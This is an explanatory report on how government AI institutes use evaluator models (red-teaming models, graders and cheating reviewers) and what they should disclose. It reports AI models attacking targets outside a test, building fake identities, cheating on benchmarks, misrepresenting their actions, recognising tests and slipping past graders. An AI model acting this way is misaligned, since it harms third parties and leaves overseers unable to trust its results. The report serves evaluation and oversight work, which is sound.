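OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the new test, in which Astra had to solve a difficult hacking exercise after earlier attempts had failed. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, but Astra had no network access, and other language models generated fake results for every tool call.

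When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. It wrote malicious contributions to an open-source project, created fake identities, and made harmless contributions first to win the developers' trust. Ruling out internet access more explicitly in the instructions reduced these attacks to 2 of 500 runs.

Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. A poor simulation could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The more obvious risk in the sabotage tests is that a target recognises the test and behaves better than usual. But if Astra attacked only when it had recognised the test, a less capable simulator would have made it look more dangerous than it was. UK AISI was running further experiments on this, and noted that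 models from other companies had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before attacking them.

OpenAI describes the simulators only as "other LLMs" working through an internal version of Petri, so its account doesn't show whether they came from OpenAI, a rival or a mix of companies, or which model graded the runs. Grading errors would matter most for the runs with explicit limits, because a grader that wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of runs would flag about five of them. That error rate would not account for the 60 attacks under the looser instructions.

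OpenAI also ran its own simulation using 54,218 programming tasks from its employees' past work. It kept each conversation up to the final step, had Astra produce that step again, and used a language model to simulate the tool results. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, then tried to tell the real records from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

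OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI controlled every stage of this evaluation, so it is less independent than UK AISI's. But OpenAI's evaluation used real tasks, so a red-teaming model would have less to invent. An institute could adapt the method to its own staff's work with AI agents, as UK AISI partly did with its Claude Code records.

### What happens when another maker's model does the job

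Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used evaluator models from several developers on the same targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each acted as the red-teaming model in 181 scenarios per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then each graded every transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had similar results and behaved best on average.

The similar results are reassuring but don't rule out favouritism. If each red-teaming model went easier on targets from its own maker, the average would hide much of the difference between Claude and GPT. Both families would still have an advantage over targets such as Grok 4, whose maker, xAI, had no model among the evaluators. Grok 4 had the highest scores for deceiving users. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them,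 so at least some of the deception was real.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct experiment. Three of the researchers work at UK AISI and one at Anthropic, which provided most of the computing. The red-teaming model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, drafts several versions of each move, and a copy of the target model criticises them and chooses the one that seems most like real use.

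The method made the tests more realistic. Asked which of two records looked more like real use, Sonnet 4.6 picked the test over a genuine conversation 26 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. GPT-5.5 did so 6 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent.

However, the tests of GPT-5.5 strayed much further from the original scenarios than those of the other models. To find out why, Ahlqvist and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. Only replacing the critic brought the tests back to their scenarios. GPT-5.5's criticism took account of the scenario's purpose about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8's.

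This experiment covered only ten scenarios and swapped the critic rather than the red-teaming model. It still shows that a helper model from a different developer can change what a test measures without favouring anyone. The method also gives the target model some influence over its own test. The researchers saw no sign that a target had exploited this, but they didn't study the risk in detail.

More realistic tests also changed how the makers' models compared. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for the two Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour had been drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in scenarios with blatant wrongdoing and nobody to report it to. The realistic tests seldom created such situations. They instead hid harmful requests in routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to go along with those requests. A red-teaming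 model that tends to use one style of attack could therefore make one maker's models look better, even if it has no bias towards that maker.

### A swap test

An institute can check whether a red-teaming model tests its own maker's models less rigorously by keeping the targets and scenarios fixed and changing only the red-teaming model. The test needs at least two targets from different makers, a red-teaming model from each of those makers, and a red-teaming model from an unrelated maker.

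The institute should begin with behaviour that happens often enough to compare red-teaming models. Unprompted sabotage won't work because every red-teaming model would probably find none. A simulated cyber test like Astra's is more suitable, particularly if a program can check whether the target tried to contact a forbidden address, because the result then doesn't depend on a grader.

Suppose each red-teaming model runs 800 tests on each target, with these invented results:

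| Red-teaming model | Violations by the Claude target | Violations by the GPT target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 7% | 12% |
| GPT | 11% | 10% |
| Unrelated model | 10% | 11% |

The combined family effect is:

*(Claude target under Claude − Claude target under GPT) − (GPT target under Claude − GPT target under GPT)*

*(7 − 11) − (12 − 10) = −6 points*

A negative result means the targets look safer when a model from their own maker runs the test. As with two graders, we can't tell from these four figures which red-teaming model is responsible, but comparing each with the unrelated model helps to separate them. The Claude attacker finds 3 points fewer violations by the Claude target than the unrelated model does and 1 point more by the GPT target, so it accounts for 4 of the 6 points. The GPT attacker accounts for the other 2. This division assumes that the unrelated model treats both targets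 equally, so a second unrelated model would make it more reliable.

With violation rates near 10 per cent, 800 runs per pairing give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point effect. The whole table requires 4,800 runs. If each run lasts 30 turns and each model reads an average of 20,000 tokens per turn, at $5 per million tokens, the computing would cost roughly $30,000. Running the same scenarios for every pairing would make the comparison more precise.

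A red-teaming model that elicits a higher violation rate isn't necessarily better. It can push so hard that it provokes behaviour no ordinary user would see, or be so clumsy that the target treats everything as a game. The institute should measure how realistic each attacker's tests are and whether they follow the scenario. It should also run each target in the product its customers use, since imitating Claude Code for every target would bring back one of the original study's ties to Anthropic.

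Once the transcripts exist, the institute can test graders separately by having each maker's model score every transcript. It should do this once with the targets' reasoning included and once without it. People should score any transcripts that a grader refuses. The alignment tests in *Pressure Reveals Character* showed almost no favouritism by graders, so the red-teaming model may be the larger source of bias.

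To study sabotage itself, the institute would need models known to commit it. It could ask Anthropic for the three saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained, ask other companies to make similar ones, and mix them with harmless models. Red-teaming models from each company would investigate all of them without being told which were saboteurs. If Claude missed Anthropic's saboteurs but found the others, while the other companies' models found them all, the institute would have direct evidence that Claude was a poor choice for testing other Anthropic models.

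Anthropic's Petri 2.0 evaluation already produced data for a smaller version of the swap test. Publishing those scores separately for each red-teaming model and grader would take little work and could reveal a large family effect, though 181 runs per pairing are too few to rule out a small one.

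## Searching test records for cheating: CAISI's and UK AISI's reviewers

A program that scores a test can't detect how the target reached the answer. Two of CAISI's tests counted as solved even though the target had cheated. In one, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough of the challenge and copied the flag from it. In the other, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular software flaw, but it sent the server random data until it stopped responding.

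Such shortcuts can greatly change a result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

Finding the shortcuts requires searching the transcripts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,518 attempts at hacking challenges, totalling about 168,000 messages. CAISI found it infeasible to read every transcript, and spot checks can easily miss rare behaviour, so both CAISI and UK AISI use models to review transcripts.

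### How CAISI's reviewers work

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system with three reviewer models. Each gets the full transcript, the target's score, the intended solution, and a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. The rubric gives examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and has an "other" category for anything new. A reviewer that finds cheating cites the relevant messages, explains its reasoning and gives a confidence from 1 to 10. An average confidence of 5 or more counts as a detection.

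CAISI defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluators built it. The reviewers therefore don't have to decide whether the target meant to cheat, because an innocent misunderstanding also counts. This gives a lenient reviewer fewer grounds for excusing the target.

CAISI began with deliberately "overzealous" reviewers, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. For example, it instructed them to flag any internet search. CAISI then read the false alarms and narrowed the rubric. Giving reviewers the intended solution helped considerably, because without it they often flagged legitimate solutions as cheating.

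### What CAISI found

The table shows the cases in which cheating produced a successful solution. People checked every case before CAISI reported it. The percentages come from CAISI's Hamin and Edelman, who present them as lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cheating.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Successful cheating | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 40 | GPT-5 found solutions online three times, o3 once | 0.3% |
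| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 498 | o3 looked up newer versions of the code in two tasks | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | o4-mini passed the tests in five tasks without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | 15 | Five OpenAI and Anthropic models achieved the required effect without exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded.

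Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode found far more cheating on Cybench than CAISI did. They gave 22 models 23 of its challenges, with no rule against cheating. In 78 of 506 attempts, or 15 per cent, the target cheated and passed, compared with CAISI's 0.3 per cent. But most of Dreadnode's targets were newer and had web search tools, and the researchers counted a search for a challenge's published solution as cheating even if the target never downloaded one. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that CAISI's reviewers missed nearly everything.

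However, their reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could miss cheating. It worked well on short transcripts but overlooked more in those with over 100 messages, where it could miss a search for the flag file at step 200, for instance. The researchers therefore had a program scan every transcript for suspicious commands and web searches. Sonnet then reconsidered anything only the program had caught, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

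### UK AISI's study of five models

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models. A single automated monitor read each model's actions and whatever reasoning was available. UK AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It then estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by testing it on cases that people had identified by hand, but did not publish the estimate.

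Each target model made 475 attempts at cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The monitor found attempted cheating in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of them. UK AISI calls these rates lower bounds, which is true only if the monitor misses more cases of cheating than it wrongly flags. If it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest attempts, about 9 of the 37 flags for Claude Mythos Preview would be false. CAISI's figures are firmer lower bounds because people confirmed every case.

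UK AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, and that to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. It doesn't say whether people read every transcript or only some.

When the institute also asked the targets whether they had done anything suspicious, the targets described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning was not a reliable guide to the cheating either. Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87 per cent of its cheating, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

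A separate reviewer is probably better than asking the target, even if the two are the same model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the risk of an action that appeared either as their own earlier move in the conversation or in a user's message in a new conversation. Models were more lenient when the action appeared as their own move, and in one test they were five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed a malicious instruction. Just telling a model that the action was its own had little effect. A reviewer that reads the transcript in a new conversation therefore avoids most of this bias, though it may still be lenient towards models from its own family for other reasons.

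### If the reviewer and the target share a maker

Neither institute names its reviewer models in its account. CAISI says only that it used three different models, so readers can't tell whether they came from one company or several. All the successful cheating it found on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified was by OpenAI models. This may reflect how the models behaved, but readers can't rule out that the reviewers were better at catching OpenAI's models than Anthropic's.

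CAISI averages its reviewers' confidence scores, so one lenient reviewer out of three can keep a transcript from being flagged. If two reviewers give confidences of 7 and 6 and the third gives 1, the average is 4.7 and the transcript passes, although a majority vote would have flagged it.

UK AISI's design depends more on one model. Suppose, for illustration, that its monitor was a Claude model that caught 90 per cent of the cheating by OpenAI's models but only 60 per cent of the cheating by Anthropic's, and raised no false alarms. Dividing each developer's reported cheating rate by the share the monitor caught would then give the true rate.

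| Target | Attempts flagged (of 475) | Reported rate | True rate in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | 15.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | 13.0% |

Opus 4.7 would move from fourth place to second. Overall, the monitor flagged 12.7 per cent of attempts by OpenAI's models and 8.4 per cent of those by Anthropic's, but in this example both companies' models cheated in about 14 per cent of attempts. If the monitor came from OpenAI and had the opposite bias, the true gap would be wider than reported.

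The best direct evidence suggests that the real bias is much smaller. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents data-modelling tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public test score but failed on new data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether each agent had cheated. On agents from other companies, the GPT judge flagged 4.7 percentage points more runs than the Claude judge. The gap was 5.6 points on Claude agents and 2.2 points on GPT-5.4's own runs. Both differences from the 4.7-point gap are in the direction expected if judges favour their own model family, but they are small enough to be due to chance.

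These judges had an easier job than UK AISI's monitor because they could see how badly each solution did on new data. In Dreadnode's study, Sonnet 4.6 was both the reviewer and one of the targets, and it had the lowest cheating rate of the 21 models caught cheating. Sonnet may have been lenient with itself, but Anthropic's models as a group had the highest rate of any company's when no rule prohibited cheating, and the program and the human checks would have caught some of the cheating that Sonnet missed.

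Even a reviewer that favours no company may miss more cheating by one company's models if those models produce longer transcripts. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that, in unambiguous cases on short programming problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cheating. But in *RH-Detect* (2026), the four strongest judges were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long transcripts involving tools than on other material. METR (2025) had built one of those collections because it had no labelled examples for checking the model reviewers it was using.

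Limited access to a model's reasoning can have a similar effect. UK AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so its monitor may have missed more of their cheating. If so, the true gap between the companies would be larger than the measured one.

### Reading what the reviewer passed

As with any grader, checking only the cases the reviewer flagged can't show how much cheating it missed. UK AISI's hand-identified examples provide some evidence of that, though they may be more obvious than the cases nobody found.

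Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend that people also review a sample of the transcripts that weren't flagged. The paper's authors come from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, so it is the nearest thing to a shared standard for this work. Suppose UK AISI had people read 150 random unflagged attempts from each company's models, with these invented results:

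| | OpenAI's three models | Anthropic's two models |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,425 | 950 |
| Flagged | 181 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 1,244 | 870 |
| Cheating found in 150 unflagged attempts | 2 | 9 |
| Estimated total missed | 17 | 52 |
| Estimated true rate | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Assuming people had confirmed the flagged cases, including the missed ones would erase the apparent difference between the companies. The estimates are rough, plausibly ranging from about 13 to 17 per cent for OpenAI's models and 11 to 19 per cent for Anthropic's. Even if people checked 150 unflagged attempts and found no cheating, the monitor could have missed it in up to about 2 per cent of all unflagged attempts.

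At an hour per transcript, the sample would take 300 hours. An institute that only wants to protect a capability score can sample from just the attempts that passed and weren't flagged, because failed cheating doesn't raise the score. To compare how often models try to cheat, it has to read failed attempts too.

Dubois and colleagues also recommend blind labelling of a set that includes passes and failures, every category in the rubric, and cases where the reviewer was unsure. They advise splitting long transcripts into pieces and having reviewers cite the passage that supports each verdict. They want evaluators to use their own data to measure any bias towards similar models, and to repeat the whole validation if they change the reviewer model.

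The paper's example shows how easy it is to lose track of which model did the reviewing. The researchers built a reviewer to detect refusals and checked it against 400 labelled samples. They name GPT-5 as the model they validated, but the next sentence reports 99 per cent accuracy for Sonnet 4.

How much checking is enough depends on what the institute wants to claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include UK AISI staff, gives the example of an agent that deletes a database. An evaluator looking for such a rare event should focus on avoiding misses, and can accept that many flagged cases will be false alarms because there are few enough for people to check easily. A claim that one company's models cheat less than another's needs more checking, because a difference between the models in the rate of either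 error can produce a false ranking.

Institutes can also reduce how much cheating reviewers have to catch. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline and to limit internet access in its cyber tests to package installation and approved websites. It also rewrote unclear rules in its prompts, which reduced the reviewers' false alarms. In Dreadnode's study, a stern warning against specific kinds of cheating cut the share of attempts that involved cheating from 33 to 8.5 per cent, but eight of the 22 models still passed at least one challenge by cheating.

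Some evidence of cheating doesn't depend on a reviewer. UK AISI discovered the attacks on real systems during its July cyber tests because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute then scanned all 122 runs automatically and had experts analyse them, according to its *Incident Report*. It is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. Network logs could also help to test a reviewer, whichever company made it. For example, if the logs record targets opening walkthrough sites in 20 runs and the reviewer flagged only 12 of those runs, it missed eight.

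## What a government evaluation should disclose about its evaluator models

An institute can measure its evaluator models' errors and correct for them, but readers can't judge that work if the report leaves it out. Independence in appearance depends on what an informed outsider would conclude, and nobody can be informed about a grader the report doesn't name. A government report should therefore give this information about each evaluator model:

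1. Its name, exact version, maker and job, such as grading or red-teaming.
2. The maker's ties to the tested company, and the institute's own ties to the maker, including free credits and early access to models.
3. How often people found it wrong, with separate figures for each family of target models.
4. The main results when a model from a second maker does the same job.
5. Who outside the institute could see the test questions and the target's answers, and on what terms.
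6. What the tested company, or anyone else outside the institute, could read or change before publication.

An institute that used no evaluator model should say so. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a program or an undisclosed model scored the test.

Outside review can come from governments as well as companies. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Unless a report lists who read the draft, readers have to guess whether such an office influenced it.

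### What existing guidance asks for

NIST took comments on AI 800-2, its draft practices for automated benchmark tests, until 31 March 2026, and in early December it still listed no final version. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual test items as well as averages. The draft also calls the release of transcripts an emerging practice. Published transcripts would help with the fourth item on the list, because outsiders could regrade them with any model. The Princeton researchers support releasing transcripts, and describe using a language model to check agents' transcripts for broken rules. Their comment doesn't name that model, although the agents they studied ran on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

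*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reports on chemical and biological tests. Three of its 28 criteria cover AI graders. The report should identify the grader's base model and any modifications, describe its instructions and share an example prompt, and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend naming the grader partly because graders can favour their own model family.

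But STREAM scores how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. A report with no comparison with people can still get full marks on that criterion if it briefly explains the omission. A company could therefore grade its new model with its older one, never check the grades, and still satisfy all three criteria, though readers would at least learn which grader it used. STREAM also covers disclosure of human graders' institutional affiliations, but not of a grader model's ties to the company under test.

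The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls for evaluators to keep *judge logs*, the records of a grader assessing the target's outputs, along with the settings and software version they used. It doesn't call for publishing the logs, but an institute that keeps them can answer questions about its grader years later.

The Network has also published a series of posts by its members under the abbreviation AAIMES. Canada's contribution, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, comes closest to the list. It calls for disclosure of the grader's version and prompt, how extensively people audited its verdicts, and the evaluator's relationship with the developer. However, "the evaluator" there means the organisation, so an institute could truthfully report that it has no financial relationship with a company whose model did all the grading.

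| Item | STREAM | Network's guide | Network's reporting post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, version, maker and job | Graders only | Grading settings kept with the logs | Graders only |
| Ties to the tested company | Human graders only | Not covered | The evaluating organisation only |
| Errors found by people, by model family | Overall agreement only | Human checks and bias checks, but not by family | Extent of human checks only |
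| Results with a second maker's model | Comparison with another grader, from any maker | Suggests several graders, from any maker | Not covered |
| Who saw the questions and answers | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Review before publication | Not covered | Not covered | Only as a possible conflict of interest |

None of the three calls for disclosure of the evaluator model's ties, its error rates by model family, or who saw the test material. Adding these to an existing form would be easy. The Canadian post links to a reporting template from CAISI, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on another draft, which covers how to measure how much AI helps people with a task.

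### What published reports disclose

The table compares five government reports against the three items that are easiest to check. "Not done" means the report's description of its method shows the institute skipped the step. "Not stated" means readers can't tell whether the institute did it.

| Report | Evaluator model named? | Errors by model family? | Second maker's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's transcript review, 2025 | Not stated, except that there were three different models | People confirmed the reported cases; rate of missed cheating not stated | Not stated whether the three had different makers |
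| UK AISI's sabotage tests, April 2026 | Red-teaming model named; grader not stated | People checked some flagged cases; error rates by family not stated | Not done for red-teaming; not stated for grading |
| UK AISI's cheating study, July 2026 | Not stated | Institute estimated missed cheating but didn't publish the figure | Not stated |
| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
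| UK AISI and CAISI's report on Kimi K3, July 2026 | No evaluator model mentioned | Not stated | Not stated |

Only the most open report gets a definite "not done" for running tests with another maker's model. In it, Souly and colleagues wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran all the sabotage tests. A ranking that treated "not done" and "not stated" alike would penalise them for disclosing this, so anyone who scores such reports should treat "not stated" as the worse result.

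The GLM-5.2 assessment does not name its evaluator model, which also hides the model's ties. The report on the sabotage tests is more informative because it discloses several of the institute's ties to Anthropic.

The Kimi K3 report names no grader model, possibly because none was used, since programs can probably score both of its cyber tests. It doesn't state whether a model searched the transcripts for cheating or who could see the tests. UK AISI and CAISI published the report on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the model's parameters, so they probably tested Kimi K3 on machines they didn't control. They wrote that they ran only a selective set of tests because of the "hosting setup", perhaps to keep other tests secret. They didn't identify the host or say whether Moonshot saw the findings before publication.

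A disclosure standard helps only if the report is published. Hsiao (2026) relayed an account in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told the US institute to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. All the model assessments NIST has listed since then cover Chinese models. Outsiders also can't tell what companies may review under the White House's testing framework, which was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it in September.

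### Arguments against naming the grader

A company that knows which commercial grader an institute uses can train its next model to score well with that grader, just as it could with a leaked in-house grader. The model might then learn to hide violations from the grader instead of committing fewer of them.

Keeping a grader's identity secret offers only limited protection against the real risk that developers will train their models to exploit it. Only a few companies make graders that an institute would plausibly choose, so a developer could train against all of them. Graders from different makers also share many mistakes, so a trick that works on one may well work on the rest. If the tested company hosts the grader, it may recognise the institute's requests on its own servers. Secrecy would then mainly hide this connection from the public, which has the most reason to know about it.

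Protecting the rubric matters more than protecting the evaluator model's name, because a developer that has the name, rubric and prompt can practise on something close to the real test. From the name alone, a developer can learn only the model's general grading tendencies. An institute can therefore publish the name at once and keep the rubric private while it is in use.

The institute can also check whether a company has trained its model to get past the grader. Suppose the named grader flags 8 per cent of an older model's answers and 4 per cent of its successor's, with no false alarms. Experts then label 500 random answers from each model and find violations in 10 per cent of both samples. The share of violations the grader catches has fallen from 80 per cent to 40 per cent. The company may have trained the newer model to get past the grader, or that model's violations may be subtler for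 some other reason. Either way, the institute knows that the apparent improvement is false and that it needs another grader or a new correction for this one's errors.

If an institute still considers the grader's name too sensitive, it can delay publishing the name. In the original report, it should commit to a release date, such as 12 months later or when it stops using the grader, whichever comes first. Without a fixed date, an institute that kept the same grader for comparisons over several years could withhold the name indefinitely. Alternatively, it can publish a list of five approved graders, pick one at random for each evaluation, and name it in the report.

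Detailed disclosure can also expose secret tests. A judge log may contain the question, the dangerous answer and the reason it earned a high score. The AAIMES Network post warns that even part of a published test can be enough for developers to generate similar training material, and therefore recommends withholding a large proportion of test questions. Error rates can also show a company which violations the institute is unlikely to count, for example if a report reveals that the grader misses 60 per cent of violations involving one laboratory technique.

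This is a good reason to withhold logs, prompts and error rates for narrow subjects, but not the name of the grader's maker or the grader's overall error rate for each family, because neither reveals a question. The Canadian post suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. An institute could publish the six items and give an oversight body the rest.

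STREAM has a similar arrangement for companies, which may leave sensitive details out of their reports if they show them to an independent third party, such as an AI safety institute, and include that body's statement about them. An institute can't be the third party for its own report, but a national audit office or a legislative committee with cleared staff could be. Another country's institute would have the technical skill, but it may use the same grader and be reluctant to criticise it. The reviewer should confirm specific facts, such as the grader's maker and the number of human labels, because if it said only that the method was sound, the public would have to trust one more body.

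An institute may also fear that readers will dismiss a sound result once they learn that the tested company made the grader, and some readers will. The institute can best defend the result by publishing the grader's error rates next to its name. Hiding a tie because people would object to it is hard to reconcile with independence in appearance, and its discovery later would do more damage than disclosing it now.

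### A model disclosure

In this imaginary example, an institute has tested whether two unreleased models, Company A's Heron 4 and Company B's Kestrel 2, follow harmful instructions. All names and numbers are invented.

> Heron 3, a Company A model (version of 14 March), graded 2,000 transcripts each from Company A's Heron 4 and Company B's Kestrel 2. No other evaluator model was used in the main test. The institute paid the public price for Heron 3, and Company A also gives it early access to new models. Experts who did not know the grader's verdicts labelled 100 violations and 400 harmless transcripts from each company's models. Heron 3 caught 80 of the violations by Company A's models and 90 of those by Company B's. It wrongly flagged four of the harmless transcripts from each company. In the main test, it flagged 115 Heron 4 transcripts (5.8 per cent) and 109 Kestrel 2 transcripts (5.5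 per cent). Corrected for the grader's errors, the violation rates are 6.0 per cent for Heron 4 (95 per cent range: 4.2 to 7.8) and 5.0 per cent for Kestrel 2 (3.4 to 6.6). The institute therefore cannot say which model is safer. It also regraded every transcript on its own machines with Company C's open-weight model, and the corrected rates were 5.7 per cent for Heron 4 and 5.2 per cent for Kestrel 2. Company A's servers processed the questions, the rubric and both models' answers. Company B consented to this, and Company A agreed to delete the material after grading. Both companies had ten working days to read a draft and could ask for confidential details to be removed, but could not change the findings. The institute removed one description of a security flaw at Company B's request. No other government office saw the draft.

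Readers can check the correction themselves. For Heron 4, the calculation is:

*(0.0575 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 6.0 per cent*

They can also see that the grader was more lenient towards models from its own maker. Correcting the rates widens the gap between them from 0.3 percentage points to 1. The disclosure leaves out the questions, the rubric and the grader's prompt, so it gives a developer little to train on beyond the grader's name.
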